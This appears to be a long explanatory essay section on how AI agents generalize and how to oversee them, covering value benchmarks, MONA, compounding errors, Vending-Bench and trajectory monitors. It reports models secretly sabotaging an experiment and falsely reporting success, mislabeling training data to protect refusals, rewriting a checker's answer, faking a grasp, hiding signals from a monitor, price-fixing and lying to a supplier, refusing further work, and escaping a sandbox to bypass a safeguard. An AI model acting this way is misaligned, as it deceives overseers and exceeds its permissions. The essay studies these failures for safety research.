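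The researchers also analyzed an idealized mixture of fixed policies. Policy i has weight wᵢ and earns an average reward rᵢ in training, and the whole mixture earns R on average. Each weight depends on an adjustable score ηᵢ, and training changes that score at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (rᵢ − R)

Policies that earn less than the best one eventually disappear. If two policies tie for the best reward, the one that started with more weight grows faster. For example, suppose two policies earn 1 point each and start with weights of 30% and 20%, while a third earns nothing and has the other 50%. The average reward, R, is then 0.5, and the scores of the first two rise at rates of 0.15 and 0.10.

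If real models behave somewhat like this, it would help explain the conflicting results on documents. Documents about good conduct give a well-behaved policy more weight at the start, which helps when good and bad policies earn the same reward in training but stops helping when a bad one earns more. The reward-seeking twins in Cohen and colleagues' theorem raise the same problem. But Barzdukas and colleagues put Alice and Bob into the model by hand, so their experiment shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't measure how often it arises naturally.

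### What a model takes from the examples

A model may also learn the wrong feature of its examples when they don't distinguish it from the right one. Suppose a person always chooses doctors who explain treatments thoroughly, and all of these doctors happen to practice family medicine. An assistant could learn that the person values good explanations, or that the person likes family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models for this problem. Each prompt contained up to 40 examples in which a user always chose the option that combined a particular value, such as avoiding harm, with a superficial feature, such as formal language. The last question put the value and the feature in different options and asked which one the user would choose.

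The models followed the value 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. More examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse. Telling the models to look for the underlying value raised the average to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

A low score doesn't always reflect a mistake, because someone who has chosen formal language 40 times may simply like formal language. People in the validation studies could tell which option matched which value, but they didn't take the test themselves, so there is no human score for comparison. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they were predicting a stranger's choices from a prompt instead of acting on values they had been trained to hold. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will pick out the feature people consider important. In the mailbox case, the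 superficial feature might be that every letter the clerk left sealed was on paper.

It would help developers to be able to predict these extensions before training. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for 66 values from Claude's constitution in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained four base models on 49 of the values, one at a time, and measured how each round of training changed behavior on all 66. If a model acted on a value in 60% of the test cases before training and 80% afterwards, the effect was 0.5, because training had closed half of the gap to 100%.

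Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other (rank correlation 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the two values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. The best possible score for a measure of this kind was about 0.89, so most of the pattern remains unexplained. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories, an effect few people would have predicted from the word "empathy". A developer therefore can't tell from a list of values what a model trained on them will do elsewhere, even in situations that people understand well.

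### Failures in newer models

Anthropic's training changes reduced the behavior they targeted. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original blackmail tests and related ones. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then looked for other failures, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes four kinds, all from simulated workplaces.

In one simulation, an agent objects to an experiment that would remove an AI model's ability to report on itself, and its managers overrule the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced a file the experiment needed with a file of zeros and reported success. Other models almost never sabotaged the experiment secretly, but they often interfered openly without permission. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, interfered in 13 of 20 runs and told the team each time.

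In another experiment, models labeled conversations in which an AI had refused an instruction involving mass surveillance or experiments meant to distress AI systems. The correct label was "non-compliant", and according to the prompt, conversations with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, so that the correct label would protect the refusals, the rate fell to 3.3%. With a stricter definition of the labels, the model answered correctly 92.2% of the time.

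In these failures, unlike the earlier blackmail, a value from training, perhaps opposition to surveillance, did carry over to a new task, but an ordinary limit on how to act on it did not. A person who objects to the purpose of a report is expected to say so or decline to write it, not to falsify it. Training that strengthens good values but not such limits could therefore make an agent more likely to overstep in a new situation.

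The rates are little evidence of how often this would happen in real use, because Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. They also caution that models may recognize a test without mentioning it. In related work, Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal signals of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Some of the improvement on the older tests may therefore depend on the model recognizing them as tests.

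### The limits of tests that people can write

Every scenario in these studies came from people or from models trained on human text, so none of the tests covers a situation outside human imagination. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the multiple-choice questions for Tice and colleagues, using articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. Lynch and colleagues wrote their own scenarios, and an AI system played the human characters. Some of the conversations in OpenAI's evaluations came from real users, but they too were describing human concerns.

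When Claude 4 reverted to pretraining, it had a story about blackmail to continue, and better stories helped. In a situation absent from human data, there may be no relevant story of either sort. The model would probably still match the situation to something in its training data, but the experiments don't show how good that match would be.

Invented worlds avoid part of the problem. The trading charter was new to the model, so Baines and colleagues could measure how it handled rules it had never seen in practice. Researchers could go further by removing a whole area of human life from a model's training data and then testing it on that area. People could score this test because they would still know the right answers, but it couldn't include situations in which people have no answer or plans they can't judge, such as the schedule of valve settings.

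## Judging plans that no person could have made

Engineers who can't follow the reasoning behind the chemical plant's valve schedule need another way to tell whether it is brilliant or harmful. In a well-documented case from the board game Go, a machine chose a move that experts couldn't explain at the time. Go also shows why an unprecedented plan can be perfectly safe, although the reasons don't apply to most of what an agent might do.

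### A move that people would almost never play

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo's Move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver of DeepMind, who was in Seoul for the match, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. Google reported after the match that a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing Move 37. The professional player Fan Hui explains in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that this figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations.

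AlphaGo had one network that learned from expert games which moves people tend to play, and another that predicted the winner from a given position. It combined them in a search through possible continuations. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the search rule in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). At each position, the search follows the move with the highest total of

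Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average predicted result of the continuations tried so far, P is the probability from the first network, and N is the number of times the search has already tried the move. A move with a probability of 30% starts with a bonus, U, that is 3,000 times as large as Move 37's, but a move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it. After 2,999 tries of the familiar move, an untried Move 37 has an equal bonus, and if it then leads to much better positions, the search keeps returning to it. AlphaGo therefore looked first at the moves humans tend to play, but could still choose a different move if its predicted result was good enough.

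If a policy always plays a move to which the reference policy gives probability p, its KL divergence from the reference in that position is ln(1/p). For Move 37 this is about 9.2 nats, so it would have fitted within the smaller budget of Cohen and colleagues' silent teachers. A terrible move that people play equally rarely would also have a divergence of 9.2 nats, because KL divergence can measure a move's originality but not whether it works. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, points out that anyone can play an original move by playing randomly, and that a move is creative only if it also works.

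A low probability also doesn't prove that no person could have found the move. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win, had the same 1 in 10,000 chance, according to Google. Move 37 was harder to judge because its purpose wasn't clear. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, recalls that he and his colleagues spent the next hour or two debating what AlphaGo's plan might be. Players now regard the move as reasonable.

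A later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. It started with random moves, played against itself, and received a reward only for winning. Silver and colleagues found that it rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, and later preferred variations nobody had known. After three days of training, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

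For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of training. A judge who scored programs by their resemblance to human experts would have ranked the weaker player higher.

### Why lack of precedent was harmless in Go

AlphaGo Zero could safely discard human openings because winning is the whole goal of Go. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the program's objective omitted no variable that it could reduce in order to win. The rules also allow a player only to place a stone or pass, so a bad plan can lose the game but can't damage anything beyond the board.

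Human practice usually contains both know-how and limits on conduct. Joseki, the standard corner sequences in Go, are know-how, since people play them because they seem to help win. A clerk's habit of leaving other people's letters sealed is a limit, and it may make the clerk slower. In Go, the program's interface enforces the limits, so the human games add only know-how, which a better player can ignore. An agent working in a company learns both know-how and limits from the same records. If reward training moves it away from human practice, it may drop the limits along with the inefficient habits, since both reduce the reward.

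Machine-checked proofs resemble Go when it comes to correctness. The checker tests every step against the rules of logic, so a proof that passes is valid even if no mathematician would have thought of it. But as Tao argued, mathematicians want more from a proof than correctness. Someone also still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

The agent also mustn't be able to alter the checker. *AI Finds A Way* describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs and tests their output automatically. FunSearch produced the largest improvement in 20 years on a problem about sets of points with no three in a line. In some runs, the same search for a higher score also led it to find the correct answer in the computer's memory and change it to something easier to match.

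### Steps, predictions and results

Outside games and formal proofs, the judge of a plan could be a person or a model trained on people's judgments. Either can assess the plan's steps, its predicted outcome or its actual outcome, and each assessment requires different knowledge.

To assess the steps, the judge needs to know what each one does and have a standard for judging it. Dharna and colleagues describe a controller, trained by reward, that learned to hold the plasma in a fusion reactor stable for two seconds. It did this partly by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The reward didn't measure the strain, but the physicists recognized the problem from the coils the controller used and asked the team not to use this strategy again, so the team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it successfully.

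Here the experts supplied a commonsense default that the reward lacked. But experts using the same kind of inspection would have rejected Move 37, which also broke a rule that every expert knew. They might find nothing wrong with the valve schedule, because each of the ten thousand settings could be within its permitted range.

People can assess a plan's predicted outcome without understanding why the plan works, as long as the forecast is accurate for the states the plan leads to and someone can say whether those states are good. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that combined simulated lasers, crystals and other optical parts to find new kinds of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. Two crystals could each produce a pair of photons linked in three possible ways, as if both were red, both green or both blue. Krenn expected the program to reach at most 3 × 3 =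 9 dimensions of entanglement with these resources, but it found an arrangement with 10.

The extra dimension came from leaving open which crystal had produced the photons. Krenn and his doctoral advisor needed several days of discussion to work this out, and then found that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn hadn't known about. Nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement.

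Krenn had good reason to take the surprising result seriously, because the simulator calculated the effect of each part from known physics, which also holds for new combinations. A learned model's forecast doesn't have that basis. The experiments on extrapolation showed that a network may return an average or continue a trend outside the range of its training data, so its predictions are probably least reliable for the plans that differ most from anything people have tried.

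Judging a plan by its actual outcome seems most reliable, but somebody has to carry out the plan first. That does little harm in a game but could destroy a chemical plant. Some effects also take years to appear, and people have to observe everything that matters. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched pairs of video clips and chose the one in which a robotic hand came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers noticed the trick, since everyone knows what holding an object looks like, and fixed it by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A false appearance of success would be much harder to notice in a large company's accounts.

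### Labels that fit both the truth and what people believe

People might avoid some of these difficulties by asking the AI system what its plan will do. Suppose the system that wrote the valve schedule has predicted that one pipe will corrode through in three years. If it reported this honestly, the engineers could reject the schedule without understanding its 10,000 settings, because they can judge a corroded pipe by ordinary standards. An honest report would help less in a situation nobody has faced, since people could know exactly what the mailbox scan would reveal and still disagree about whether to allow it.

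Training a system to give such reports is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the people asking the questions. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable. They first prove that if a capable enough system has enough information to work out the truth, its honest answers are exactly the true ones, so rewarding true answers seems like a good way to produce honesty.

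People can reward only what they believe to be true. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. If the labels on all 1,000 training programs are right, a model that reports the truth gets a perfect score. So does a model that reports what the engineer would conclude, which means the labels can't show which of the two the training produced. Friedl and colleagues call this second model an evaluation simulator. If both models are then given 100 programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, the honest model answers "incorrect" every time, while the simulator answers "correct" every time.

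Mistakes in the labels make this worse. Suppose the engineer always misses one kind of bug, and 20 of the training programs contain it. The honest model now scores 980 and the simulator still scores 1,000, so training favors the simulator. More generally, if an evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator. "Fully capable" here means earning the highest possible reward under any change in circumstances.

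The impossibility theorem covers the case in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor any one of several agents that are equally capable in training, it may produce the simulator instead of an honest agent. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. It covers training that depends only on the agent's behavior, and questions about the value of a single variable, such as whether a program is correct.

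Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables. This makes their problem easier than the real one, because a system might predict the plant's behavior using quantities that engineers have no name for. The assumption about indifference is more open to challenge, since real training methods do favor some solutions over others, though it isn't obvious which. A simulator has to represent the engineer's mistakes as well as the code, which might make it more complicated. But a base model has been trained entirely to predict what people write, including their mistakes, so reporting what people would believe could be the smaller change.

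Developers can also try to get around the theorem by using evidence other than behavior. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal activity. This feedback might distinguish a model that represents a bug and hides it from one that missed it. Another option is to improve what people can observe. Astronomers had to infer Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. Better tools let people check more answers, although some will always remain hidden.

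Researchers can also test whether honesty extends from easy questions to hard ones. For example, they could plant bugs that the engineer who labels the training data can't find but other experts can. A good result would be encouraging, but it would only cover bugs that somebody understands.

### Approving one step at a time

Another approach is to keep the agent from learning plans that its overseer can't follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose this in *MONA*, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reward training strengthens an action if it leads to a high total reward, including rewards that arrive many steps later. An agent can therefore learn a setup whose purpose nobody understands, as long as it eventually pays off. MONA removes the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be:

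- Ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer can think as far ahead as they like, but must not base approval on what actually happens after the action. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. Suppose simple and thorough tests both score 0.9, and the program later scores 1.0 on simple tests but only 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary training favors simple tests because their total is higher, 1.9 against 1.5. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the score for the tests, which is 0.9 either way, so the model has no reason to make them easier.

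Farquhar and colleagues found this pattern in practice. The agent with ordinary training wrote correct but trivial tests, passed them, and did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured score but wrote better programs, even though both agents received the same feedback. The researchers had instructed the model to program badly at the start, to leave room for improvement. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work, but not how much it would help a normal coding agent.

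In another experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The agent with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an otherwise identical English teacher's finances with suspicion. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its performance.

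The hidden signals returned when Farquhar and colleagues stopped asking a model to assess the summary and instead let a fixed copy of the decision-maker finish the task, using the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced that copy. Judging a plan by its actual outcome brought back the behavior that judging it by foresight had prevented, even though outcomes seem more objective.

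An overseer's foresight doesn't have to be perfect. In a small grid world, an agent could earn extra reward by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing two boxes into a hole instead of one. When the overseer's approval was accurate, an agent that optimized one step at a time pushed in only one box, as intended. With very noisy approval, the agent had to optimize over more steps to do the task well. At least one setting still avoided the trick, but optimizing over too many steps brought it back.

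MONA has no effect on cheating that takes only one step. The coding agent could still write a program that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. If an agent submitted all ten thousand valve settings in a single document, MONA would treat the whole schedule as one step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate. The agent still has a reason to make each action look better than it is, so it can mislead the overseer the way the robotic hand misled the people watching it.

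The main drawback is that the agent can't learn good plans whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues say that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA. Most professionals in 2016 would have given the move, a fifth-line shoulder hit, low approval, and the eventual win could not have corrected that approval. The method can still exceed human performance, because a person may recognize a better next step without being able to find it. If the approval equals the expected result of letting an expert finish the task, choosing the action with the highest approval at each step does at least as well as the expert, and often better.

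If overseers consulted a research team or a prediction market before approving a step, the agent could learn plans that no single overseer understands, but the overseers would have to trust the forecasters. In the loan task, traders in the market might notice the hints about nationality, correctly predict a high score, and so reward the agent for the hints without telling anyone about them.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could usually detect and correct cheating. The case for MONA gets stronger if reward training leads language models to strategies as unfamiliar as Move 37. There is no reason to use it for Go, where the final score captures everything that matters. Using it at the chemical plant would mean giving up some of the extra output until someone could explain why the new schedule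 was safe.

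## Long chains of ordinary steps

MONA depends on an overseer who can tell whether each step is worthwhile. But an overseer could have approved every step taken by the agent that tidied a firm's records over a weekend, and the firm would still have lost its only copy of a contract.

Long sequences of actions can reach situations absent from human data through drift or composition. Drift starts when a small error takes the agent to a state that its data covers less well, where it is more likely to make another error. Composition can happen without errors, when each step is acceptable by the usual standards but the steps together produce an outcome nobody would approve. Making an agent more accurate reduces drift, but it may increase the danger from composition because an accurate agent can complete longer sequences.

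### How small errors compound

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time sounds reliable. But if its errors are independent and a single one ruins the task, it completes 10 steps 90% of the time and 100 steps only 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to calculate how many steps H an agent can take before its success rate falls to a chosen level s, given its accuracy p on each step:

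H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. A short test could hardly detect this difference in accuracy, but the more accurate agent can take on tasks ten times as long.

An imitator's errors may not be independent. A car that has learned from good drivers may drift slightly toward the edge of the road, where it has few examples because good drivers rarely go there. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that errors of this kind can grow with the square of a task's length. If an imitator errs with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. It has T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and that mistake may lead it to get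 all the remaining steps wrong, of which there are at most T. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the bound is 10 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 for an agent that always returned to familiar states.

This is a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that length matters much less under certain conditions. The imitator must minimize the logarithmic loss, as language models do in pretraining, and learn one policy for all steps instead of a separate one for each. It must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and the total reward per episode must have a fixed limit. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, training then limits the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in the episode. If that chance is 2%, the imitator loses at most 2% of the maximum reward, whether the episode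 has 100 steps or 10,000. If the total reward grows with the number of steps, the lost reward grows in proportion to that number instead of its square. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes didn't make the imitators worse.

People don't fit these conditions very well. When the expert's behavior varies, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are easy to recover from. No model is likely to represent people exactly, either, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) found that without an exact representation, errors can compound again, and efficient algorithms can reduce this compounding only to a limited extent. Foster and colleagues also compare the imitator with an expert on episodes of the same length. Nobody has demonstrated a week of uninterrupted office work at an agent's speed, so their guarantee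 wouldn't cover an agent doing that.

### How a model's own history misleads it

Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words and their numbers. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in over half its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

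To find out why, the researchers changed the earlier answers in the models' histories. With an entirely correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy dropped as the researchers inserted more wrong answers, even in larger models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text predicts more mistakes after a history full of them. Mixtral similarly began to predict that a teacher who had already been silent would stay silent. However, versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before each answer stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training can therefore remove this effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning, at least on a simple task.

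A similar problem is goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its instructions over time. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) found it in every agent tested. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each agent managed a simulated fund and had to maximize profit while messages urged it to buy stocks in low-emission companies instead. Over 30 steps, the newer models hardly drifted.

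The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the goal. In a related test, the goal changed partway through. Many models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

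Leaving existing arrangements alone is often a sensible default because, as Amodei and colleagues argued, those arrangements may reflect what people want. The inference fails if an earlier agent made them after drifting from people's intentions. As agents take over more work from one another, their surroundings will become weaker evidence of what people want.

### Whether failure becomes likelier as a task goes on

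The research organization METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete by how long a person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. The model also predicts that tasks an agent can finish 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it finishes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord took the pattern as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks, perhaps because they corrected more of their mistakes.

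Ord later changed position in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), concluding that the risk of failure falls during a task. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a curve across many tasks can't establish this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 10% chance in each hour of an easy one. If half the tasks of every length are hard, the agent completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. The implied risk drops from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second, even though the risk is constant within every task.

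Repeated attempts can help distinguish these explanations. If the risk within each task is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. In the example, both have a probability of 53%. If agents do worse than that on two-hour tasks, this suggests the risk rises as a task goes on. Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data and found no model for which the evidence clearly favored a falling risk. For the five leading models in an earlier release of the data, the evidence favored a rising risk. The results depend on several assumptions, including that repeated attempts are independent, and the same pattern could arise if human working time is a poor measure of difficulty. Experiments like those of Sinha and colleagues, which vary the length of a single task, avoid that last problem.

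The kind of error also changes with length. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions many times and divided their errors into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which is not. If an agent deletes a different wrong folder in each run instead of the same one, its error is mostly variance. The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. This was true even within a single question, where longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones but about equally accurate.

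Hägele and colleagues expect failures on long, difficult tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They tested models from 2025 on tasks with known right answers. If the pattern holds more widely, one run without errors is weak evidence that an agent will keep to its commonsense defaults in the next. Combining several attempts made the answers more consistent, but an agent can't do this with an action it can't undo.

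### Running a simulated business

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of the testing company Andon Labs gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but some of its runs failed badly.

In the shortest run, the agent assumed that an order had arrived because its delivery date had come. When it couldn't stock the machine, it concluded that the business had failed and announced that it was closing. The daily fee continued, so the agent treated the charges as theft, tried to report them to the FBI, and then refused to do any more work. A person who had closed a business and saw money still leaving the account might also report a crime. The agent applied a sensible default to a false belief about what had happened. Checking the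 stock again later that day would have corrected the first mistake.

Limited memory doesn't explain these failures well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and agents with more memory performed worse. Failures also occurred outside simulations. Anthropic put a modified version of Claude in charge of a small shop in its office, where it lost money and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

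Later models did much better on long runs. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Claude Opus 4.6 was the first to pass the vending test reliably, although it used ruthless tactics. The current version of the test, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is still the amount of money at the end.

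As breakdowns became less common, other problems became more prominent. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competition in which three models began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations and lied to a supplier about having a cheaper quote. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

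These agents no longer lost track of the task, but they pursued a proxy reward that left out honest dealing and fair competition, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems. Price fixing is centuries old, so the situation is familiar, but a model that can keep up a strategy for a year has many more chances to exploit what its reward leaves out.

### Conversations without a person

Drift can also occur when there is no task. When Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely, over 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to a nearly wordless exchange of symbols. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) recounts this finding and the possible explanation that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. If every reply were 10% warmer than the last, the thirtieth would be about 17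 times as warm as the opening message, although no single reply would stand out from the one before.

Ko and Geiping tested whether other models also have characteristic end points. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and measured how similar the replies were in meaning. Conversations between copies of the same model started out alike, then moved toward a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing sides. When two different models talked, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku tended to draw its partners toward its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation.

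Newer models can behave similarly to Claude Opus 4. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual or symbolic phase in the first half of long dialogues and stayed there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also assigned the phases, so the classification isn't fully independent.

These conversations did no harm, but they show how a long series of ordinary replies can become strange. A human partner would probably have changed the subject or gone home. Training data contains few records of how a conversation goes when neither speaker gets tired or bored.

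### Acceptable steps with an unacceptable result

Many everyday rules rely on people taking a limited number of actions. A colleague on a coffee errand knows to phone before spending a hundred dollars. An agent that applied this default separately to each purchase could make 400 purchases of $90 in an afternoon, spending $36,000 without checking with anyone. People sometimes split up large payments to get around such limits, and banks watch for this. But an agent could do it unintentionally, because it had 400 things to buy.

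Persistence has a similar effect. Suppose each attempt to get past an obstacle has a one in a thousand chance of revealing a weakness in it. A person who gives up after five attempts will find a weakness about 0.5% of the time, but an agent that makes a thousand attempts will find one 63% of the time. Trying again is ordinary behavior, and most advice about work encourages it. People rarely need to ask how many attempts are too many, because they run out of time or patience first.

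OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, the same one that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring and soon saw unwanted behavior that its existing evaluations had missed. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way out of its restricted environment.

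In one test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, a task from a public competition. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the competition's instructions asked entrants to submit results on a public website. The model followed the competition's instructions and spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and a series of later records used it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same task.

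The earlier models may have simply given up at barriers, even though they appeared to follow the commonsense default of stopping and telling someone. OpenAI reports that they were less persistent and failed to find a weakness. Tests couldn't distinguish giving up from respecting a barrier until a model was able to keep going and get past one.

### Judging the whole trajectory

In another case OpenAI describes, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A safeguard blocked its first attempt, and the model found a way around it. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. Its safety controls had mostly checked whether an action was allowed, and it now wanted them to also check what outcome the actions were leading toward.

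OpenAI's examples support this conclusion less clearly than the lost contract does. Publishing the results broke an explicit instruction, so that step was unacceptable on its own. In the other case, the model wrote that it was trying to get around the safeguard, so a reviewer who read only that step and its explanation could have objected. The safeguard failed partly because it checked the form of an action but not its purpose. With the contract, even a reviewer who knew the purpose of each step would have found nothing wrong.

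OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops. If the model appears to be bypassing a constraint, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also created new evaluations from the incidents, gave users a better view of long sessions, and trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. After restoring limited access, it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the first several weeks.

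These results are encouraging, but OpenAI gives no rates, and the model didn't necessarily attempt the same things in the replays. One of the missed actions would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. The incident looks minor if judged by its outcome, but the same action could have done real damage on another occasion.

To prevent a loss, a trajectory monitor has to act before the trajectory is complete. The manager who sees the whole weekend's work can spot the missing contract, but by then the backups are gone. A monitor would have to notice, before the last deletion, that an earlier folder merge had removed the other copy. Like the agent it is watching, it therefore needs to keep track of facts that didn't matter when they first appeared.

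False alarms also accumulate over long runs. If a monitor checks a harmless session 1,000 times, and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, there is a 63% chance that it will interrupt the session at least once. OpenAI reports that its first safeguards were deliberately conservative and that it has since tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Too many interruptions may lead users to approve whatever the monitor has paused.

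A trajectory monitor applies to the whole sequence, like the limit on total KL divergence that Cohen and colleagues recommend. But someone still has to decide which overall outcomes are acceptable, and that is much harder for the mailbox scan than for the lost contract.

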